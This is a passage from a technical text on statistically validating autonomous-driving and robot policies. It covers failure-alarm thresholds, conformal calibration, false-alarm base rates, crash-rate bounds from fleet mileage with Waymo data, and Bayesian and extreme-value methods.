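The simplest method is to watch a score during normal driving and put the threshold slightly outside its usual range. Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2020) did this in *Tactical Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation* for a simulated truck on a one-way, three-lane highway. Ten networks estimated the return of each possible action. The score was the standard deviation of the ten estimates divided by their mean, so here a high score meant danger. After about four million training steps, the score settled near 0.01 for the actions the truck chose, and the researchers set the threshold at 0.02. The truck could take only actions that scored below 0.02, and it braked hard if there were none.

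They then tested the truck in situations absent from its training. Oncoming vehicles gave scores above 0.2, ten times the threshold. In another test, a vehicle was stopped 300 meters ahead. Keeping the same speed still had the best average estimate across the networks, but its score rose above the threshold as soon as the stopped vehicle came within the 200-meter sensor range, and the truck braked in time. A truck controlled by a single ordinary network braked too late and crashed. In a third test, a car approached from behind at 55 m/s in the next lane. Changing lanes scored above 0.025 and gentle braking about 0.015, so the truck stayed in its lane until the car had passed.

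These tests show that disagreement between networks can reveal unfamiliar traffic. But the researchers picked the situations themselves and tested only a handful, so the results can't establish a miss rate. They also switched the threshold off during the ordinary test drives, so they have no count of how often it would have made the truck brake unnecessarily.

### A baseline policy as the threshold

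Developers can use an older policy's expected return in each scenario as the alarm threshold, instead of choosing a fixed number. They flag the scenario if the new policy's lower bound is below that return. A bound of 0.60 sets off the alarm at a quiet junction where the older policy scores 0.90, but not in a difficult merge where it scores 0.50. This suits a car that can hand over to a fallback planner, because the comparison shows which of the two should drive. As with the handover rules, developers also need a fixed minimum, here based on their acceptance threshold, in case both policies are bad.

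Neither method limits the share of failures that the alarm will miss.

### Calibrating the threshold on recorded failures

*Conformal calibration* does limit that share, and it needs surprisingly little data. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, applied it to warning systems for cars and robots. If a low score means danger, as with a lower bound on the return, the procedure is as follows:

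1. Collect $n$ cases in which the policy failed, no more than one from each drive.
2. Compute the score that the alarm would have given each case before the failure.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest.
4. Choose an acceptable miss rate $\varepsilon$ and use the score in position $k = \lceil (1-\varepsilon)(n+1) \rceil$ as the threshold.
5. Flag every new case that scores at or below the threshold.

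With 59 recorded failures and an acceptable miss rate of 5%, $k$ is 57, so the threshold is the third-highest score. The next failure's score is equally likely to fall in any of the 60 positions among the recorded scores. Three of those positions are above the threshold, so the chance of a miss is 3/60, or 5%. With fewer than 19 failures, $k$ is larger than $n$ and the only safe rule is to flag everything. Luo and colleagues round $k$ down instead of up, so their limit on the miss rate is slightly higher, at $\varepsilon + 1/(n+1)$.

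The tests used two public collections of driving data. An off-the-shelf model predicted where other vehicles would go, and the system warned the driver if it predicted that one would come too close. With only 50 to 70 unsafe examples for calibration, the average miss rate over 100 random splits of the data stayed within the limit. On one of the collections, fewer than 1% of safe cases set off the alarm. There were enough unsafe examples because "unsafe" meant a short distance to another vehicle, not a crash.

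The limit on the miss rate holds even if the score can't distinguish safe cases from unsafe ones. When Luo and colleagues replaced the score of a robot gripper's alarm with random numbers, the miss rate stayed within the limit, but the alarm went off in 90% to 95% of the safe cases. With the real score, the false-alarm rate was 11% at a 5% miss rate and 4% at a 10% miss rate. A guaranteed miss rate therefore doesn't show whether an alarm is useful unless the developer also reports the false-alarm rate.

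The guarantee is also an average over all the calibration sets that developers might have collected. *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control* (2022) found that many individual detectors calibrated this way exceeded the promised error rate. In the example with 59 failures, there is a 43% chance that the chosen threshold will miss more than 5% of future failures, and a 6% chance that it will miss more than 10%. A company that calibrates once and installs the result in its whole fleet needs more certainty than that. It can instead use the highest of the 59 scores as its threshold and be 95% confident that the miss rate is at most 5%, though it will get more false alarms. Luo and colleagues' formula for this stronger guarantee requires about 600 failures, because it uses Hoeffding's inequality, which is needlessly cautious here.

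### When new cases differ from the calibration cases

All of this assumes that the calibration failures and the next failure are exchangeable, meaning that any order of them is equally likely. The procedure ignores safe cases, so the share of failures in the data doesn't matter, and developers can search for failures deliberately. But the failures they find must resemble later ones, and they may not if the car moves to a new city or the calibration failures came from a simulator. A new software version can also fail in new ways. If the old version's failures were mostly late braking, an alarm calibrated on them may not detect the new version creeping into junctions.

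Importance weights can correct for a change of policy. *Conformal Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes* (Foffano, Russo and Proutiere, 2023) uses them to predict a range for the new policy's return from another policy's trajectories. If the weights are exact and the logs include everything the new policy does, the range has its stated coverage. If the weights are estimates, the coverage can drop by up to half their average absolute error, so an average error of 0.1 could reduce 95% coverage to 90%. Weights estimated from human driving can be wrong by much more than 0.1 over a sequence of a hundred decisions.

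A detector can also update its threshold while it is in use. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) does this for robots, using only successful runs. In most simulated tests, the false-alarm rate stayed between 8% and 9%, but it rose to between 19% and 37% under "compound drift", when failures became frequent. Updating after every run, including failures, reduced false alarms to 0.5%, but the detector then flagged only 29% of the failing runs, compared with 94% when it learned from successes alone. Presumably the detector had come to treat the failures' scores as normal.

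### Failure detectors for learned policies

Most recent detectors set their threshold from successful runs because failures are scarce, so their guarantee limits false alarms, not missed failures. *SAFE* (2025), for example, monitors robot policies that follow spoken or written instructions. It uses a small network to estimate how likely the robot is to fail, based on the policy's internal signals. *SAFE* calibrates the threshold over whole runs, which matters because the chance of a false alarm grows with repeated checks. If each of 100 independent checks had a 1% chance of a false alarm, the run would have a 63% chance of at least one.

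The detector's area under the curve averaged 0.78 on tasks it had not trained on, compared with 0.74 for the best method that only measured how unfamiliar the internal signals were. Training on failures helped, but a detector with a score of 0.78 still ranks a successful run as more dangerous than a failing one about 22% of the time.

Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) argue in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* that unfamiliar observations alone are a poor warning sign because a policy can often handle something new. Their detector, FIPER, raises an alarm only if the robot's observations have been unfamiliar for some time and its planned actions are unusually uncertain. Across five simulated and real environments, it was more accurate and warned earlier than the detectors they compared it with. Requiring both signs can reduce false alarms and cannot add any, but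 the detector can then miss a policy that is confidently wrong.

Small calibration sets limit the false-alarm rates that such detectors can guarantee. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) uses a percentile of its calibration scores without correcting for their number, so it calls its error level approximate. With 20 successful runs, an uncorrected 95th percentile would allow about 9.5% false alarms instead of 5%. With five runs, even a threshold at the most extreme score gives a false-alarm rate of one in six, which is why *Streaming Failure Forecasting* could not set a threshold for a 10% rate on its real robot.

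*Drive the Thoughts* (2026) tests an alarm for driving models that put their reasoning into words. The alarm checks whether the planned path matches the stated reasoning, and can wait until several recent plans have failed the check before going off. The choice of rule for when it goes off trades missed inconsistencies against false alarms. The test used only 92 cases, 25 of them inconsistent, and didn't measure whether acting on the alarms would make the car safer.

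### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a policy fails in one of every 100,000 encounters. Its alarm catches 95% of the failures and wrongly flags 1% of the other encounters. Ten million encounters would turn out as follows:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Policy fails** | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| **Policy succeeds** | 99,999 | 9,899,901 | 9,999,900 |

Only about one alarm in 1,050 is real. In general, if $p$ is the failure rate, $d$ the share of failures caught and $f$ the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

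$$\frac{pd}{pd + (1-p)f}.$$

Catching every failure would barely help, because still only about one alarm in 1,000 would be real. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 105,000. Published tests can hide this problem because failures are far more common in them. In a test set where 31% of cases are failures, 98% of the same system's alarms would be real.

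An alarm that is nearly always false can still be useful before release. In this example, developers who investigate only the flagged 1% of encounters will find 95% of the failures. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) points out that the risk of a failure without warning is at most the miss rate times the failure rate. That bound is one in two million encounters here.

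On the road, the same alarm would make the car stop needlessly about 100,000 times to prevent at most 95 failures. If more than one in 1,050 of those stops caused an equally bad crash, for example because the driver behind reacted too late, the alarm would do more harm than good.

Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, worked out this balance for two simulated robot-arm policies. An alarm made the robot stop and start again. Their formula for the highest false-alarm rate at which the alarm is still worthwhile amounts to

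$$f^* = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{d\,S}{C},$$

where $S$ is the average saving from stopping a failing attempt early and $C$ is the cost of a needless restart. The policies failed in 14% and 11% of attempts. Even a perfect detector that recognized every failure at once could afford a false-alarm rate of only 2.0% to 3.3%. One real detector, which the researchers had tuned for 5% false alarms, produced 7.25% on new data, when it could afford only 1%. A detector modeled on *SAFE*, also tuned for 5%, produced 26.5%.

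The real detectors passed 61 of 75 comparisons on five common measures of accuracy and timing. But none of them clearly beat never intervening in any of the 15 comparisons that weighed the harm from failures against the harm from false alarms. All the failures in this study were timeouts, which do little harm. A crash does much more, so an alarm in a car could be worth using even if it gave far more false alarms for each failure it prevented. Driving developers should still compare their alarms with never intervening, because ordinary accuracy scores don't include that comparison.

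Evaluators should also check whether the alarm comes early enough. An alarm half a second before a collision counts as a success in most accuracy scores, but it may leave no time to brake. For one policy, Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues restarted 66 failed attempts from many points in each attempt. Only 34 of the attempts had any point from which carrying on or using a scripted recovery had a good chance of success.

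### How many failures the test needs

If an alarm catches 10 failures out of 10, its detection rate could still be as low as 74%, because an alarm that catches 74% of failures would catch ten in a row about 5% of the time. The 95% lower bound on the detection rate after $n$ catches and no misses is $0.05^{1/n}$:

| Failures, all caught | Detection rate is at least |
|---|---|
| 10 | 74% |
| 30 | 90% |
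| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

Establishing a catch rate of at least 95% takes 59 failures if the alarm catches them all, but 93 if it misses one. Catching nine failures out of ten is only enough to establish a rate of at least 61%. The failures must also be independent of one another and must not have been used to develop the alarm, so a developer who calibrated on 59 failures needs another 59 to test the result.

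If one encounter in 100,000 ends in failure, collecting 59 failures on the road would take about 5.9 million encounters. Developers therefore use simulated failures, staged failures or near-crashes, and can claim a detection rate only for the kinds of events they used. The false-alarm rate is much easier to measure because safe drives are plentiful.

An alarm can also test well by relying on a shortcut. Every failure in the robot-arm study lasted the full 220 steps, so a score that only counted elapsed time separated failures from successes perfectly. For one real detector, the area under the curve fell from 0.979 to 0.637 when the researchers used only the early part of each attempt. Developers should compare an alarm with a trivial rule such as a clock. They should also test it separately within each type of maneuver, because an alarm that only recognizes left turns will look good if most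 failures happen in left turns.

### Three hundred bounds at once

Developers who compute a separate 95% bound for each of 300 scenarios can expect up to 15 of the bounds, on average, to be too high. In those scenarios the policy is worse than its bound, and the alarm may not go off. If all the bounds come from the same networks, the errors are likely to occur together, so most datasets might produce no errors and an unlucky one might produce a hundred.

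Dividing the permitted error equally among the 300 bounds, 1/6,000 for each, makes them all hold together with 95% confidence. With 10,000 logged drives per scenario, this would lower the capped bound in the earlier worked example from 0.84 to 0.79. That reduction is acceptable, but few scenarios have so many drives. If the bound is the minimum of an ensemble, the same error level requires 5,999 networks, so an ensemble of practical size can't support the claim that a policy is reliable in every scenario.

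Developers need this correction, or fresh data, before they approve the policy for only the scenarios with the highest bounds, just as they do when they pick the best of several candidate policies. They don't need it if they only use the bounds to decide what to test next.

### Crashes in ordinary conditions

Alarms based on disagreement or unfamiliarity rely on a lack of data being a sign of danger. This is doubtful if, as Liu and colleagues argue, modern driving software can fail unpredictably in routine traffic. They conclude that tests shouldn't concentrate on rare cases, and cite the study mentioned earlier, in which over 90% of automated-vehicle crashes reportedly happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behavior beforehand.

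That study, *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024), compared 2,100 crashes of vehicles with some automation to about 35,000 crashes of human-driven vehicles. About 5% of the 2,100 happened at work zones or the sites of earlier incidents, and 1.8% involved inattention or poor driving. The "over 90%" figure probably refers to the remaining 93% or so.

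The figure is weak evidence about driving policies. In 1,001 of the 2,100 crashes, the vehicle had only driver assistance, and a human was responsible for the driving. The other vehicles were automated, but humans were sometimes driving them too. Of the 67 that rear-ended a human-driven vehicle, 72% were under manual control. Human drivers rear-ended automated vehicles 252 times, and those crashes may reveal little about which situations were unfamiliar to the software.

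The figure also doesn't account for how much driving takes place in ordinary conditions. If unusual conditions made up 1% of driving and 7% of crashes, they would be about 7.5 times as dangerous per mile as ordinary ones, even though 93% of crashes happened in ordinary conditions. A crash on a straight, dry road may also involve a combination of movements missing from the policy's training data, which crash reports don't describe.

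Abdel-Aty and Ding also matched 548 crashes of automated vehicles with crashes of human-driven vehicles at similar places and times. The odds that the vehicle had been turning were twice as high in the automated vehicles' crashes, and the odds that it was dawn or dusk were about five times as high. Both are everyday conditions, which fits the argument of Liu and colleagues. But these odds describe the mix of crashes, not the risk per turn. If the software prevents most other crashes, crashes during turns will make up a larger share of those that remain, even if the software turns as safely as a human.

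A test of actual alarms supports the objection better. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026) tested alarms for the planner VAD on recorded drives. It counted a failure if the planned path was on average more than two meters from the human's, or led to a collision that the human's path avoided. Scores for how unfamiliar the network's internal signals were had areas under the curve of 0.500 and 0.526, practically the same as guessing. A small network trained on past failures reached 0.900 using only the car's motion, the planned path and the navigation command. For LaneSegNet, which maps lanes from camera images, unfamiliarity was more useful, at 0.729, but a network trained on failures again did better, at 0.825.

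The score of 0.900 overstates how well the trained alarm would predict danger, because a path that differs from the human's may be safe. When failure was defined as passing within a meter of another road user, no alarm scored above 0.705. But unfamiliarity did badly enough that developers shouldn't rely on it alone.

The objection applies less to the lower bound, because the bound is also low when the networks agree that the policy drives badly, even in a familiar left turn. But the bound still does not reveal rare crashes. To find those in familiar situations, developers can train an alarm on past failures or flag situations that resemble known failures. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* takes the second approach, measuring the distance to states in which a person judged that the robot had gone wrong.

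Developers should also test some randomly chosen scenarios that no alarm has flagged, because only those can reveal failures the alarms miss. In the earlier example, however, only one in two million unflagged encounters is a failure, so a random sample of ordinary size would almost certainly contain none.

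## Estimating a rare failure rate from miles driven

Developers can measure how often a policy fails by letting it drive and counting its failures, including those an alarm would have missed. A good policy fails so rarely that the count will be small or even zero, so developers need an upper bound on the failure rate that holds for such counts.

### The Poisson bound and the rule of three

Suppose crashes happen independently of one another at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per mile. The number of crashes in $m$ miles then follows a *Poisson distribution* with mean $\lambda m$. After $k$ crashes, the 95% upper bound is the rate $\lambda_U$ at which a count of $k$ or fewer would have only a 5% chance:

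$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} e^{-\lambda_U m}\,\frac{(\lambda_U m)^i}{i!} = 0.05.$$

With no crashes, only the first term remains, so $e^{-\lambda_U m} = 0.05$ and $\lambda_U = 3.00/m$. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. To show that a policy has fewer than 3 crashes per million miles, the limit chosen earlier, a developer needs 1.0 million miles without a crash. With one crash, $\lambda_U m$ is 4.74 and the distance rises to 1.6 million miles. For the limit of 1.5 crashes per million left turns, the developer needs 2 million turns without a crash, or about 10 million miles if the car turns left every five miles.

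A good policy can easily fail the shortest test. The last column below gives the chance that a policy passes if its true rate is 1.28 crashes per million miles, the rate Teoh and colleagues found for Waymo.

| Crashes allowed | Miles to drive | Chance of passing at a true rate of 1.28 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 million | 28% |
| 1 | 1.6 million | 40% |
| 2 | 2.1 million | 50% |
| 5 | 3.5 million | 71% |
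| 8 | 4.8 million | 83% |

A developer who wants a fair chance of success should therefore plan for nearly 5 million miles, even though the policy's crash rate is less than half the limit. If crashes cluster, for example because one faulty map affects fifty cars on the same morning, the Poisson bound is too low.

### 275 million miles without a death

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, RAND Corporation, 2016) contains the best-known use of the rule of three. The US traffic death rate was then 1.09 per 100 million miles. Dividing 3.00 by that rate gives the distance that a test fleet would have had to drive without a death, 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would have needed about 12.5 years to cover it. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone can't establish safety before release.

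The latest rate is 1.02, for the first half of 2026, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* (2026). That raises the requirement to 294 million miles. But the rate is usually lower in the first half of the year than in the second, as the quarterly figures in NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities And Fatality Rate* (2026) show. The estimate for all of 2025 is 1.10, which gives 272 million miles, almost the same as the original figure.

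The time needed has changed much more. Waymo's fleet drives over 4 million miles a week, so it covers 275 million miles in about 16 months. But the fleet carries passengers, so this evidence is gathered after release.

The national rate is also the wrong comparison for a fleet, because it measures deaths, while a fleet's records show how many of its cars were in fatal crashes. In data from Teoh and colleagues, human drivers in Waymo's cities were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles on roads other than freeways, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. A fleet would have to drive 136 million miles without a fatal crash to show that its rate is lower.

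### Below a limit, or below the human rate

The limit of 3 per million is an exact number, but the human rate is an estimate with its own error. If the fleet and the humans crash at the same rate per mile, each crash in the combined data has probability $m_a/(m_a+m_h)$ of belonging to the fleet, where $m_a$ and $m_h$ are the miles driven by the fleet and the humans. Analysts compare the two counts by checking whether the fleet's share of the crashes is too small to be due to chance.

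Random error in the human crash rate has little effect on the comparison with human drivers, because humans drive so many miles. Waymo demonstrates this with 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles, a rate 71% below the human rate. The confidence interval for that reduction is nearly the same whether the human data cover 100 million miles or trillions. This answers the common objection that a robotaxi fleet has driven too few miles to be compared with a whole country.

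Errors in how analysts construct the benchmark are more serious, and the confidence interval doesn't account for them. Analysts can calculate how large such an error would have to be to overturn the result. In the data of Teoh and colleagues, Waymo's crash rate is 0.32 times the human rate, with a 95% interval from 0.25 to 0.40. The estimated human rate would have to be 2.5 times the true rate before the interval reached 1, where the two crash rates are equal.

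The distance needed depends mostly on how much better the policy is. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) reports RAND's calculation that a policy with 20% fewer deaths than human drivers would need about 5 billion miles to show that it is better. The paper criticizes RAND and others for relying on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for low counts. That inaccuracy matters for a handful of deaths but makes little difference here, since 5 billion miles would include over 40. A bigger problem is that a policy with exactly this advantage would pass only about half the time. An 80% chance of passing would take roughly 11 billion miles. Police-reportable crashes are far more common, so about 13 million miles would give a 50% chance of detecting a 20% improvement.

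### Looking at the data more than once

The 5% error rate applies to a single test whose length is fixed in advance. Suppose a developer plans to drive a million miles without a crash, has a crash, and extends the test to 1.6 million miles. After a second crash the developer extends it to 2.1 million, and so on. A policy with a true rate of exactly 3 crashes per million miles has a 5% chance of passing at the first stage, 7.6% by the second and 12% by the fifth, and it would eventually pass if the developer kept extending the test.

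A *sequential test*, of the kind Abraham Wald devised in the 1940s, allows any number of looks. The developer compares how well two rates explain the data, here the limit of 3 per million and a hoped-for rate of 1 per million. After $k$ crashes in $m$ million miles, the ratio of the two likelihoods is $e^{2m}/3^k$. If the true rate is 3 or more, the chance that this ratio ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The developer can therefore check every day and stop once

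$$m \ge \frac{\ln 20 + k \ln 3}{2} \approx 1.50 + 0.55\,k.$$

Without a crash, this takes 1.5 million miles instead of 1.0 million, a reasonable price for being able to look at any time.

Waymo has repeatedly updated its comparison, reporting a reduction in serious-injury crashes of 92% at 170 million miles, 94% at 220 million (Waymo, 2026), and 95% at 271 million. Repeated analysis can't explain reductions this large, but it matters more for borderline results, such as those for one city or one crash type. Changing which outcomes are emphasized can have a similar effect. Waymo's website began to focus on the most severe outcomes in June 2025, according to its release notes (Waymo, 2025). That choice is defensible because severe crashes are easier to compare, but an outside analyst should still check the minor ones, which Waymo continues to publish as downloads.

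### What the fleet records show

Waymo's figures to June 2026 cover 271.3 million driverless miles in five areas. The counts below are calculated from its published rates and reductions. The intervals come from the Poisson formula, with the human rate treated as exact.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
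| Airbag in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

The reduction in injury crashes has been stable. An earlier Waymo study, summarized in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, already found an 80% reduction at 7.1 million miles, and the fleet has since moved into new cities. The serious-injury count is less certain than its interval suggests. Waymo confirms these crashes from police reports and marks a case as "unknown" if it can't get the report in time, so the count of three may leave out a few.

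Some results are too uncertain to judge. Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta each have no serious-injury crashes, which Waymo lists as a 100% reduction. In Los Angeles, human drivers would have had about ten over the same distance, so zero is strong evidence that Waymo's rate is lower. In Atlanta, they would have had about two, and a fleet no better than humans would have a 15% chance of having none. Head-on crashes with an airbag deployment (9, against 13 expected) don't differ significantly from the human rate. The results exclude freeways because Waymo has driven too few miles on them.

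Deaths are also too rare. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal Waymo crashes in 50 million miles, but human drivers would have had only 1.1 on average, and a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had none a third of the time. Waymo doesn't report fatal crashes separately because it considers its mileage too low for a statistically significant result. At a rate of 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, humans would have had about six in 271 million miles, so Waymo could show a significantly lower rate only if it had had at most one, including crashes that were someone else's fault.

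Waymo instead cites a simulation study that reconstructed fatal crashes of human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with Waymo's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but reconstructing crashes caused by humans can't reveal new kinds of fatal crashes that the software might cause.

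No other fleet has a comparable record, because the other operators don't publish their driverless mileage. IIHS, the insurance institute behind the study by Teoh and colleagues, lists 50 police-reportable crashes for Cruise, 10 for Zoox and 10 for other companies in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Waymo has to report its crashes too, but it publishes its mileage voluntarily. IIHS wants a national requirement to report miles.

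### Objections to the comparisons

Waymo's crash rate was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% below it in San Francisco. Streetsblog USA suggests that the difference may come from inconsistencies in which crashes count as police-reportable. Data from Teoh and colleagues support this, since injury crashes made up 53% of recorded human crashes in San Francisco but 29% in Phoenix, which suggests that San Francisco's police record fewer minor crashes. For injury crashes alone, Waymo's rate in San Francisco was 76% below the human rate, so the 35% figure probably understates its advantage. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3% above the human rate, but that figure is based on two crashes, and the interval runs from 87% below the human rate to nearly four times that rate.

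Other critics argue that Waymo has fewer injury crashes partly because some of its cars are empty. Among Waymo's police-reportable crashes, 81% of those with an empty car caused only property damage, compared with 55% of those with passengers. If crashes with empty cars had caused injuries as often as those with passengers, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would fall from 81% to roughly 74%. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes have fallen by about as much as injury crashes. This shows that empty cars explain only a small part of the reduction in injury crashes.

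Remote staff sometimes advise the cars, so people question whether the cars are really autonomous. This doesn't matter for a comparison of crash rates, because the service includes those staff. But the measured rate is for the software and staff together, so a developer who reduced the number of staff would need to measure it again.

Waymo counts a crash only if something touched its car, a gap that gets less attention. If a robotaxi stops suddenly and two cars behind it collide with each other, the comparison leaves the crash out. Police data also leave out human drivers in the same position, so the comparison is consistent. But it could still favor the software if robotaxis cause such crashes more often than people do.

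Robotaxis may also add traffic, which Teoh and colleagues warn could reduce or reverse the benefit to the public. Waymo answers that total mileage would have to rise by over 80% before crashes increased, but this arithmetic is wrong. If robotaxi miles replace human ones and the crash rate is 82% lower, robotaxis could drive more than five times the human miles they replace before crashes increased. If the miles come from trips that people would otherwise have made by train, or not at all, every mile adds some risk. The objection concerns how people use the service, not the policy's failure rate.

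### Matching crash reports to miles

NHTSA's crash reports don't include mileage, so analysts have to combine them with a source of mileage data. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* does this to propose a way for insurers to set premiums. It keeps the Waymo reports in which the automation was verifiably engaged, takes the latest version of each report, and assigns each crash to a city. This leaves 648 crashes in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin from June 2025 to April 2026.

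It estimates that about 116 million miles were driven in the period by interpolating between totals that Waymo has announced, such as 170.7 million by December 2025. It then divides those miles among the cities in proportion to each city's total through December 2025.

| City | Crashes | Estimated miles | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 254 | 36.4 million | 7.0 |
| Phoenix | 134 | 46.6 million | 2.9 |
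| Los Angeles | 186 | 25.7 million | 7.2 |
| Austin | 74 | 7.3 million | 10.2 |

The last step distorts the results because the service is oldest in Phoenix and has grown faster elsewhere. Waymo's later totals imply that Phoenix supplied about 26% of the four cities' miles in the first half of 2026, not 40%, and Austin 11%, not 6%. With those shares, the rates would range only from 4.5 in Phoenix to 7.0 in San Francisco. The correct rates probably lie between these and the original estimates, since the crashes go back to June 2025. Much of the apparent difference between cities may therefore come from the mileage estimate. Analysts should use miles from the same city and months as the crashes, which they can get from Waymo's regular data releases.

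### Pooling versions and cities

Waymo's published rates combine every software version since driverless service began. Waymo defends this as normal practice in road-safety research, where studies of automatic braking combine data from several manufacturers, and notes that recent miles make up most of the total. A pooled rate is suitable for estimating how the service has affected safety so far, but a release decision concerns the next version, and pooling can obscure a high crash rate in a single version. For example, if 90% of the miles come from versions with 0.5 injury crashes per million miles and 10% from a new version with 2.0, the pooled rate is 0.65.

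Evaluating each version separately takes time. At Waymo's benchmark of 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles, a new version needs to drive about 14 million miles without such a crash to show that it is better than human drivers. The whole fleet drives that far in less than four weeks. Showing the same for fatal crashes would take about eight months, by which time the company may well have replaced the version. Even large differences can be due to chance. In the data of Teoh and colleagues, Waymo's crash rate fell from 1.75 per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024, but the drop isn't statistically significant because the rates are based on only 16 and 47 crashes.

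Insurers face the same problem with small groups of customers and use *partial pooling*. They estimate each group's rate as a weighted average of its own record and the overall mean:

$$\hat\lambda_c = Z_c\,\lambda_c + (1 - Z_c)\,\bar\lambda, \qquad Z_c = \frac{E_c}{E_c + K}.$$

Here $E_c$ is the number of miles in city $c$, and $K$ is smaller when the cities' true crash rates differ more. In the pricing paper, Phoenix has a weight of 0.455, so its estimate is 0.455 × 2.90 + 0.545 × 5.59 = 4.4 crashes per million miles. Austin has a weight of 0.115, so its estimate falls from 10.2 to 6.1.

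The paper tested this idea by predicting each city's crashes from the other three. Using a single rate for all cities did far worse than partial pooling, with a log-likelihood of −133 against about −28. But most of that gap comes from Phoenix, where the mileage estimate is doubtful. Giving more weight to cities with similar roads did not clearly improve the predictions, and the paper estimates that detecting an improvement would take about twelve cities.

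The version estimates are less convincing. The model estimates that the most common version has a crash rate about 14 times that of its predecessor. Waymo's announced totals don't break down miles by version, so the difference probably reflects how much each version drove. The paper also predicts about 1.2 crashes per million miles for Boston, 1.0 for Denver and 0.7 for Miami, well below all four observed rates, apparently because these predictions leave out the effect of the most common version. An insurer or developer shouldn't rely on these predictions. To estimate each version's crash rate, analysts need its mileage, which operators could easily publish.

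### Adding what the developer already believes

The rule of three ignores anything known about the policy before the first mile. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message on a system-safety mailing list, makes this objection to Kalra and Paddock. Nobody would put a car on the road without good reason to think it safe, so the useful question is how much the driving adds to that confidence.

Bayesian statistics answers this by starting from a *prior*, a probability for every possible failure rate, and updating it with the data. The result can depend heavily on the prior's shape, which nobody really knows. *Conservative Bayesian inference* asks for much less. The developer states only a confidence $\theta$ that the failure rate is at most some target $\varepsilon$, and the calculation uses the least favorable prior that fits this statement. To show that the rate is below a limit $L$, the least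 favorable prior puts probability $\theta$ exactly at $\varepsilon$ and the rest just above $L$. After $m$ miles without a failure, the probability that the policy meets the limit is at least

$$\frac{\theta e^{-\varepsilon m}}{\theta e^{-\varepsilon m} + (1-\theta)e^{-Lm}}.$$

Take the 2025 rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles as the limit and a tenth of it as the target. Reaching 95% then takes the following distances:

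| Prior confidence in the target | Miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 10% | 519 million |
| 50% | 297 million |
| 80% | 157 million |
| 90% | 75 million |

The classical figure is 272 million, so the method saves miles only for a developer who is already fairly confident. Much of the final 95% comes from the prior, and the developer has to defend that prior with other evidence, such as simulations or the record of earlier versions. A regulator should ask for the prior confidence along with the result. A single death reduces the guaranteed confidence to zero, because the least favorable prior puts $\theta$ on a rate of zero, which the death rules out. To avoid this, the developer also has to assume a lowest believable rate.

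### Extrapolating from near-crashes

Near-crashes are far more common than crashes, and *extreme value theory* offers a way to estimate one from the other. Suppose developers record the post-encroachment time of every encounter, the gap in time between two road users at the same spot, which is zero in a crash. They call anything under one second a near-crash and fit a curve to how far below one second these encounters fall. For a wide range of processes, the most extreme values approximately follow a *generalized Pareto distribution*, so the chance that a near-crash comes closer by at least $y$ seconds is

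$$\left(1 + \frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi},$$

where $\sigma$ sets the scale and $\xi$ the shape of the tail. At $\xi = 0$ the formula becomes $e^{-y/\sigma}$. Setting $y$ to one second gives the chance that a near-crash turns into a crash.

Suppose a million miles produce 300 near-crashes, and the best fit is $\sigma = 0.20$ and $\xi = 0$. Each near-crash then has a chance of $e^{-5}$, or 0.67%, of being a crash, which gives 2.0 crashes per million miles. But two other pairs of values would fit the same near-crashes almost as well. With $\sigma = 0.22$ and $\xi = -0.1$ the estimate is 0.7 crashes, and with $\sigma = 0.18$ and $\xi = 0.1$ it is 3.6. The policy might therefore be well within the limit of 3 or above it.

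The method also assumes that crashes are extreme outcomes of the same process that produces near-crashes. This is plausible for misjudged gaps but false for a car that fails to detect a pedestrian at all, because such a car may have no near-crashes with that cause before it hits someone. The measure also has to include danger from behind, because nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes are front-to-rear, and in the data of Teoh and colleagues the Waymo was usually the car that got hit. Developers can use these estimates to notice early that a new version is getting into more close encounters, but they should confirm the crash rate by counting crashes.

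## Estimating a rare failure rate in accelerated simulation

Counting crashes on the road is the most direct way to measure a failure rate, but it takes millions of miles of driving among people who never agreed to be in a test. Developers can instead estimate the rate in simulation before release. Because they control the simulated drivers, they can make dangerous behavior much more common than it is on real roads and correct the estimate with importance weights.

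### Why plain simulation is slow

Plain simulation means running ordinary traffic many times and counting the crashes. If each of $N$ runs ends in a crash with probability $p$, the standard error as a share of the estimate is

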